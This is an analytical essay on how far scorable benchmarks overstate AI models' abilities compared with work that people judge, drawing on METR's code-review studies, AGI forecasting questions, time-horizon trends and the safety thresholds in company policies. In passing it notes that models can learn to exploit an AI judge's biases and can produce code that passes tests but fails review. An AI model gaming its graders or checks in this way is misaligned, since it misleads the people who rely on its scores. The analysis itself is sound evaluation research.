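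*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker form of invariance, in which the attribute affects scores equally in both groups but one group can start from a higher baseline. The invented case fits if judged work is the attribute. For both people and models, ten more marks on judged work go with ten more on the battery, but models score 20 points higher on the battery than people with the same marks on judged work. An evaluator could then use battery scores to compare two people or two models, but not a person with a model.

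### Choosing questions chooses who looks able

The Stanford-Binet, the American version of Binet's intelligence scale, is an early example of how the choice of tasks can affect test results. When Lewis Terman tried it on American children, girls did slightly better than boys from ages 5 to 13. Grégoire (2024), in *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls*, reports that some later writers dismissed this result, and a similar one from David Wechsler's adult test, as a product of how the two men chose tasks. Both had admitted leaving out tasks they considered unfair to one sex.

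Grégoire, who has advised the developers of the Wechsler tests, thinks the effect was marginal. Seven of the eleven parts of Wechsler's first test came from the US Army's tests of 1917, and the army had no obvious reason to balance tasks between the sexes when it was selecting men.

A less balanced selection of tasks would favour one sex, as more recent data show. In the French sample for the 2016 version of Wechsler's test for children, boys and girls had almost the same average IQ, but girls were ahead by 0.31 standard deviations on processing speed, and boys by 0.18 on a reasoning task that involves numbers. For the same children, a test of speed alone would put girls nearly five points ahead on the usual IQ scale, and a test of only the reasoning task would put boys almost three points ahead.

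The Golden Rule case involved a more deliberate choice of questions. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black individuals sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS) and the Illinois insurance director. They argued that the state's licensing exam for insurance agents had little to do with the job and discriminated against Black candidates. The parties settled in November 1984. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) gives the terms. ETS would prefer questions that at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered correctly, and on which the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. It would use other questions only when it ran out of these.

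Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, examined the results of the Golden Rule settlement. They were not neutral, since one had advised Golden Rule and the other two belonged to its law firm. In 1985, before the new forms came in, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. By 1987, among candidates with similar education, Black pass rates on the general part of the exams had risen significantly, while white pass rates had barely changed. On the 1986 forms, the average racial gap per question was 10.1 percentage points on one traditional form and 6.8 on one settlement form, but two other settlement forms had gaps of about 10. The topics and their weights stayed the same throughout.

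Critics thought the rule wrongly treated performance gaps between groups as bias. ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, said that inferring bias from different performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap". Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow tried the rule on SAT questions and concluded in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) that it was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and valid. If one group has had less training, the questions that best separate trained from untrained candidates will also have the largest gaps, so the rule will tend to discard them. ETS's president later said that he had "made a mistake" in approving the settlement.

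ETS preferred to detect differential item functioning by comparing candidates who had the same total score. Shapiro and colleagues objected that this method assumes the total is fair. If every question favours one group by the same amount, none will stand out. The same objection applies to AI benchmarks. If automatic scoring favours models throughout a test, comparing its questions with one another will not reveal the bias. Only a comparison with judged work from outside the test could do that.

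### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An unfair licensing exam harms the candidates who fail it, whereas an AI model's inflated score harms the people who rely on it, through no fault of the model.

Definitions of predictive bias usually concern groups that differ in a way irrelevant to the job, as race is to selling insurance. A model's training, however, strongly affects what it can do. If models' judged work falls short of what their battery scores predict, the scores may still accurately record uneven abilities, even though the prediction is wrong. Removing the questions on which models beat people by the largest margin, as the Golden Rule procedure might, would hide real skill. It makes more sense to keep the questions and use a separate prediction line for models.

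That line would have to be based on a small and unstable group of models. Developers release a few dozen independent models and replace them within months, whereas tens of thousands of people take a licensing exam, and next year's candidates will be much like this year's. But an evaluator can give the real work to a model that failed the test. Shapiro and colleagues point out that employers rarely have this option, since they never see how rejected candidates would have done the job.

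The largest difference between AI systems and students as test-takers is that developers can train a system through a million marked attempts at the same sort of question. Students practise for exams too, but no school could give a pupil that much practice.

### How training on verifiable rewards favours scorable tasks

In a January 2026 note, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explained why scorable tasks tend to overstate models' abilities. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and developers already train their models extensively on such tasks. It is therefore hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance at all, because a benchmark maker has to build more realistic ones than the AI companies have built for themselves.

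In one common version of training on verifiable rewards, a model learns from how each of its attempts at a task compares with the average score. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a programming problem and 4 pass the tests. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

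Two passing attempts both receive a reward of +0.75, even if one is tidy and well documented and the other is a mess that nobody else could maintain. Training may improve tidiness indirectly, if tidy code is more likely to work, but the reward does not depend on tidiness.

A benchmark that needs automatic checks resembles the tasks used to train AI systems, because the makers of both needed problems that a program could mark. Scores can therefore rise faster than judged performance even if nobody has copied any questions.

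Training on work that experts must judge takes much more labour than training on work that can be scored automatically. If an expert took an hour to mark each attempt, 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. Developers can use AI judges instead, but a model can learn to exploit a judge's biases.

Progress also differs widely between tasks that programs can score. In a note, METR reports that models have fairly similar time horizons (the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete with 50% success) in mathematics and software. Their horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, partly because their visual perception is poor.

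### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Software is a good place to look for the bias, because evaluators can mark the same piece of code both automatically and by review. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, published in August 2025, did this with code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. METR used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, though with so few tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 57%.

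METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes, and none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each one. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and the estimate for those averaged 26 minutes. All four did not include adequate new tests, and three had poor documentation. These faults were about as common among the changes that had failed the developers' tests, which suggests that the automatic score carried little information about them.

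The reviewers knew that a machine had written the code, and they did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually strict standards. METR fixed some of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

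METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which suggests their standard is noisy, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this generous adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

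Automatic tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI warns that developers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can reject other solutions that work. METR checked a small sample of rejected changes and found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues. In that benchmark, at least, the automatic scoring was too lenient much more often than too strict.

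METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Human developers get comments from reviewers and try again, while each model had one attempt. Better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The bias may be considerably smaller than 24 points for an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with good support.

### Gains that carry over, and judges who know

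AI systems have also improved at work that people judge, which would not have happened if training on verifiable rewards improved only what automatic checks can detect. The maintainers accepted more work from newer models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests do not score. METR had already noticed in 2025 that agents were making progress on documentation and other "softer" goals, and thought performance on these might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

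The Remote Labor Index shows that AI systems have also improved at judged work outside software, although part of the rise came from changes in how the agents were run. Training on proofs and programs may teach models habits that help with almost any task, such as checking their own work. But developers also train models directly on judged tasks, so a rise in judged scores doesn't show how much of the improvement carried over from training on scorable tasks.

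The other objection is that the judges may be biased. If people mark work down when they know a machine produced it, a model's judged scores will be too low, and its scores on scorable tasks will look inflated by comparison. In the invented case, judges who took 20 points off all machine work would account for the entire gap. Psychologists have the same problem when they check a test against supervisors' ratings of job performance, because a biased supervisor can make a fair test look biased or hide real bias in the test.

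This could have affected METR's 2025 reviewers, but it is a weak explanation for the 2026 results, since METR did not tell the maintainers who had written the code. The maintainers might still have recognised some of the old human changes, or guessed from the style that a model had written a new one. A more direct check would be to show the same work to two groups of judges, tell one group that a person made it and the other that a machine did, and subtract any difference between their judgements from the estimated bias.

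### Which comparisons are biased

Comparisons between people and models are the most likely to be biased. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes but only about a third to a half of the models' changes that had passed the same tests. The invented case has the same pattern, with equal automatic scores but unequal judged quality. METR cautions against treating this as a fair comparison, because the projects had already reviewed and accepted all of the human changes. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but both the evidence and the training mechanism suggest that scores on scorable tasks overstate models' ability relative to people's.

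Comparisons between models are safer, because an advantage that all models share cancels out. But developers train their models differently, so the advantage may be larger for some than for others. In the same study, 61 of GPT-5's changes and 60 of Claude Opus 4's passed the automatic tests, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Claude models.

Comparisons between years are biased only if the gap between scorable and judged performance changes. Suppose last year's best model scored 70 on the battery and 55 on judged work, and this year's scores 90 and 65. The battery shows a gain of 20 points, but judged work has improved by only 10. METR's data are weak evidence of such a trend. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. The difference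 fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automatic pass rate.

The trend could also reverse. If AI judges become good enough to train on, developers can improve documentation, advice and prose much as they now improve code, and the scorable battery might underrate their newest models. An evaluator who relies on scorable tasks would need to collect some judged work from each new generation of models to keep the prediction line up to date.

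## Effects on forecasts

Forecasters also have reason to prefer scorable tasks. If someone predicts AGI by 2030, people must be able to agree at the end of 2030 on whether it arrived. Forecasting websites call deciding the outcome "resolving" a question, and they publish the criteria in advance. Once a question is resolved, anyone can score the forecasts. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the penalties show which forecasters' probabilities are reliable.

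Precise questions also expose mistakes that most forecasters share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI models' benchmark results outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. If the question had been whether AI would become "much more capable", nobody could have shown that the panellists' forecasts were wrong.

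Exact criteria don't guarantee a result, though. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was about a Turing-test competition, and the website eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous". Checking whether a competition has awarded a medal is easy, but only while the competition is still being held.

### Four tests for a general AI system

The best-known scorable question about AGI is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote. A single system must be able to do four things:

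- Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it.
- Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

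A program can mark the last two tests, and people can inspect the car. The Turing test needs judges, but there is a right answer to whether they are talking to a person. A judge could ask for a business plan, but a mediocre one would pass if a person might have written it. So none of the criteria tests whether a system can choose a good research direction, write a good novel or run a company. Barnett later called these criteria out of date and wrote a new question that relies entirely on a long Turing test with expert judges. The new question resolves by counting the judges' ratings, so a criterion can depend on judgement and still give a definite result.

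Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the original question, lists three ways the original can resolve. Someone can demonstrate the system, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. A company with a stake in the answer can therefore settle the question, even though it consists mostly of scorable tests. Greg Brockman's announcement did not settle it, and the original question was still open in November 2026, when its roughly 1,900 forecasters put the date at 15 April 2030.

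### Which way exclusion moves the date

Barnett's question requires a system to pass every test. A system that passes all the tasks on a list also passes any subset of them, so removing tasks can only make the date of AGI earlier or leave it unchanged. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance on the full list must give it at least 30% on the shorter one. The date stays the same if the last task to be passed is one that remains on the list, such as the model car.

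The question's wording differs between copies. The Metaculus text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserved in February 2026 requires only a 90% average on the exam test, while Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% on every subject. A system that did very well in every subject except law might pass the Metaculus version and fail Manifold's, but any system that passed Manifold's would also pass the Metaculus version.

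If AGI is defined as reaching a certain average score, excluding the judged tasks can make the forecast date earlier or later. Suppose the pass mark is 80, scorable and judged tasks have equal weight, and scores on both rise by 10 points a year. Excluding the judged tasks then makes the date a year earlier if their scores are 20 points below those on scorable tasks, and a year later if they are 20 points above.

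| Scorable score today | Judged score today | Years to 80, all tasks | Years to 80, scorable tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 70 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the second row, excluding tasks without agreed scoring makes the forecast date for AGI a year and a half later. This can happen because models already score high on some tasks graded by judgment and low on some tasks with agreed scoring. For example, AI graders rate the best models' GDPval work highly, while GPT-6 Astra does poorly on AutomationBench.

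Both rules depend on the assumption that excluding tasks doesn't change what developers work on. If a well-known definition of AGI dropped judged tasks, companies might put more effort into the remaining tasks and reach their pass marks sooner.

### METR's time horizon

Many AI forecasts start from the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced this measure, and it has been based almost entirely on scorable tasks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used time horizons in its original model to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

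METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. Then it fits a curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

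If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter because it has only two adjustable numbers. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model has got no worse at short tasks. METR warned about this in January 2026.

In March 2025 the leading models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. From mid-2024 it doubled about every four months, according to Wiblin. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

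METR acknowledges other limits. The human testers have about five years' experience but little prior knowledge of each project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

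Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these limits make it impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. He points out that engineers who maintained a project finished tasks 5 to 18 times faster than METR's hired testers, and that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. His conclusion seems too strong for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error the size of the differences between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

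Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who used the rapid progress in that shorter range to predict progress on longer tasks would probably expect too much.

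### Extrapolating to a month of work

An invented forecast shows how much can depend on leaving out judged work. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(167 / current horizon)

Starting from 16 hours, the horizon needs about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon on judged work were only a twentieth as long, or 48 minutes, it would need about 7.7.

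| Kind of work | Horizon today | Doubling time | Months until the horizon is 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable | 16 hours | 4 months | 14 |
| Judged, same pace | 48 minutes | 4 months | 31 |
| Judged, half the pace | 48 minutes | 8 months | 62 |

A forecaster who applied the first row to all work would be 17 months too early if judged work improved at the same pace, and four years too early if it improved half as fast. By comparison, a 10% error in the doubling time would change the 14-month forecast by less than a month and a half.

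Errors in the starting point can matter more. In April 2026, Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, which is longer than the wait in the first row. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%.

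METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 hours in about seven months. If the horizon for judged work were again 20 times shorter, it would take 23 months to reach 167 hours at the same pace and 46 months at half the pace.

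### A large gap between scorable tasks

The factor of 20 in that example is invented, but a similar number appears in a real comparison. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% horizon was around 20 times longer on some software engineering (SWE) tasks than on METR's suite. These tasks are easy and inexpensive to check and need no new ideas. The expected factor had been about four. Both sets of tasks are largely scorable, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between METR's suite and judged work.

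On easily checked tasks, an AI agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its work against them. Failing tests reveal bad decisions, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In one trial, agents attempted two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. On a machine-learning task that was also easy to check but needed good ideas, they made the equivalent of a few days to just over a week of progress.

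Greenblatt divides tasks into ones the AI can easily check for itself, ones only the developer can readily check, and ones that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. For random tasks inside AI companies, many of them presumably messier than METR's, the horizon is shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three. At a four-month doubling time, that means a delay of four to six months, whereas a factor of 20 would mean a delay of 17 months. A forecaster who excluded every task without agreed scoring would still have to decide how many self-checkable tasks to include, and that choice could move the forecast date more than the exclusion did.

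Greenblatt also warns that AI systems have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. Greenblatt suspects that taste in a field comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, unless developers have trained the model heavily in that field. Pretraining may be improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. A doubling time of eight months for judged work is therefore not an extreme assumption, though Greenblatt gives no horizon for taste.

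Even so, the results roughly doubled Greenblatt's probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Few of the tasks in that research are easy to check, since most need expensive experiments or a lot of judgement. But the results were better than expected, which is evidence about AI in general, and progress on easily checked tasks was speeding up. Fast, cheap programming could also accelerate the research that improves AI at other tasks. Results on scorable tasks can therefore bring forward the forecast date of a milestone that depends on judgement, even when those tasks are a poor sample of the work.

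### Whether the gap is closing

The 31-month and 62-month forecasts differ only in how fast judged work improves, and nobody has measured this well. Wiblin said in July 2026 that no evaluation could show whether AI was improving faster on clean tasks, which are well specified and give quick feedback, or on messy ones like running a company, where results take months to appear and may never show whether a decision was right. AI was clearly getting better at both, but they are so different that it isn't obvious what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one and 10% better at the other.

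Scorable and judged tasks could both be measured by how long they take people. An evaluator would need to test successive generations of models on judged tasks of many lengths, with a panel deciding which results were acceptable. If the judged horizon stayed at a twentieth of the scorable one and both doubled every four months, the judged horizon would stay 17 months behind. If the judged horizon instead doubled every eight months, while the scorable one still doubled every four, the scorable horizon would go from 20 to 40 times the judged one in the next eight months.

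METR's November update includes some judged tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap between models and people, but METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models to find out whether it is closing.

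Wiblin also doesn't know how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If the benefits spread widely, more of the same training might bring AI up to human level at messy work. If they don't, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at running a small business. Despite this uncertainty, he shortened his timeline for AGI by about a year during the first half of 2026. He thinks full automation of AI research is plausible in 2028, but that a slower path into the mid-2030s is still a real possibility.

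### Differences of wording and differences of belief

Published dates for AGI can be decades apart because forecasters may disagree about the future or may be predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, helps separate these explanations because the same panel answered several questions.

The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. No occupation can be left out, but a system can fail a tenth of the tasks in each one. In management or counselling, surely more than a tenth of the tasks lack agreed scoring, so a system could not qualify on the scorable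 tasks alone.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

In each column, the same people give dates about 20 years apart for a scorable milestone and a much broader one. Some of that difference comes from the higher standard and the number of occupations, so judged work doesn't explain all of it. The gap of two or three years across a row reflects a difference of belief, because different people are answering the same question. The public's median for the software question was 2037.

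The figures of 2050 and 2047 also apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Given the experts' 75% point of 2065, their overall median would be in the late 2050s. Metaculus' forecast of April 2030 is for an easier event and came from different people half a year later, so the gap between 2030 and 2050 does not represent a 20-year disagreement about AI.

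Earlier in 2026, a Metaculus listing gave September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the general one. It also gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the general system. One reason is that when delays have a long tail of slow outcomes, the median of the total is later than the sum of the medians. Another is that far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. The general system must also be able to build a model car.

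Beliefs can change quickly even when a question's wording stays the same. Metaculus' estimate for the general system was April 2033 in February 2026, three years later than it was in November. That month, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Based on the same investigation, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards that automation leading to runaway progress, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. The institute's panel answered its questions in April and May, so its medians don't reflect this evidence.

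### Linking a narrow forecast to the event that matters

A precise forecast of a narrow event may be more useful than a vague forecast of the event people care about. A river authority that forecasts the water level at a bridge can check its accuracy every day and improve, which it could not do if it forecast "serious flooding". But householders also need to know what water level at the bridge would flood their homes. Forecasts of scorable AI milestones need a similar link to the events people care about.

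Forecasters can be asked how likely the scorable event is, and then what else will be true if it happens and if it doesn't. Suppose they give a 60% chance that a system will pass a set of scorable tests by 2030. If one does, they give a 40% chance that experienced managers will also accept its business plans by then, and if none does, a 5% chance that managers will accept any system's plans. The overall probability of acceptable business plans by 2030 is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26, compared with the 60% a forecaster would give by treating passing the tests as equivalent to producing acceptable plans.

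Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a rough example. It resolves when the Metaculus question does, based on whether the person who wrote the Manifold question feels comfortable calling the system AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the system would fall short, though only a handful had taken part. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt with a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. Such a survey can show whether people disagree about what AI will score or about what the score would mean.

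A panel can resolve the second question by majority vote. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question asks for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. An earlier question about scenarios for 2030 instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description, and the institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) explains why this was a mistake. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, although the first forecaster thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. The institute later corrected its wording.

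If a panel will vote far in the future, forecasters also have to guess the opinions of people they can't identify. The institute launched its panel as a three-year survey, so nobody knows who would vote on whether AGI exists in 2050. A paired question with a short delay would avoid most of this problem. For example, it could name the judges now and have them mark the system's work, without knowing who produced it, within six months after the system passes the scorable tests.

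## Effects on safety thresholds in company policies

An AI company that relies on the wrong tasks to measure capability may release a model without the safeguards that its own safety policy requires. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added new thresholds to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

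The thresholds mostly concern specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and rarely depend on whether a system is an AGI. A company could therefore drop tasks without agreed scoring from its definition of AGI without changing any threshold. Excluding these tasks matters when staff decide what evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The table paraphrases one threshold for each of four dangers.

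| Danger | Company | Threshold | Main evidence | Parts with agreed scoring | Parts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Benchmarks, staff surveys, interviews, trends | Benchmark scores | Whether models could replace the staff; what caused a faster pace |
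| Biology | Anthropic | A model could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon of catastrophic potential | Question sets, trials on harmless tasks, expert opinion | Answers to questions with known solutions | Whether the model's help would be enough in practice |
| Cyber | OpenAI | A model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help | Hacking tests, expert opinion | Whether an attack on a test system works | Whether test systems resemble well-defended real ones |
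| Manipulation | Google DeepMind | A model could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm | Experiments with volunteers | How many people change an answer or a choice | Whether the influence was manipulative; how much harm would follow |

Of the four dangers, cyber has the most agreed scoring, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. OpenAI has two levels for each danger, High and Critical, and it had rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber. When OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, it relied on expert assessments as well as test results. Tests alone probably could not have ruled them in or out, because testers may not attack a working power grid.

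Leaving out tasks without agreed scoring can make a threshold trigger too early or too late. If a dangerous outcome also requires a skill that the tests omit, models will reach the threshold before they are dangerous. If the omitted skill is itself the danger, a model can become dangerous without doing any better on the tests.

### Research judgement as a bottleneck

AI research requires some skills that have agreed scoring and some that don't. A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, watches it run and decides what the result means. A program can check much of the code, but the choice of question is much harder to score because researchers rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen another.

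If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its pace. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. But faster coding also lets a team try more ideas, which partly makes up for not choosing them any better.

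Anthropic tried to measure research judgement directly in *When AI builds itself* (2026) by comparing research directions Claude proposed with those its staff had taken. An AI judge rated Claude's proposal better in 64% of the cases where staff had made a mistake and in 20% of those where they had chosen well. The 64% is weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem, because almost any alternative has a good chance of beating a known mistake. A junior researcher's proposals for the same cases would have been a useful comparison.

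The value of Claude's advice also depends on how often staff make mistakes. If they make mistakes in a quarter of cases, Claude's direction would be better in 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% = 31% of all cases. Staff would have to make mistakes about 68% of the time for Claude's direction to be better in half of all cases. Claude could still be very useful if it could identify which decisions were mistakes, but these percentages don't show whether it can. An AI judge may also favor the kind of proposal that an AI makes.

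When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a finished model.

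A computer can measure whether inference code works and how fast it is, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. The agents did worse on the inference task, which is probably the more scorable of the two, so it would be a mistake to read the gap between 79% and 25% as the gap between scorable and judged work. The overall figure is also hard to compare over time, since researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks.

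The 46% also leaves out every decision researchers kept for themselves. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two reports with that title, defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

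### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask employees how much AI helps them. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, shared comments on an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Heavy users at Anthropic had reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. Scores on all the AI research tests in the card also had little room left to rise.

One participant in the discussion didn't believe the speed-ups, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their own speed.

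METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

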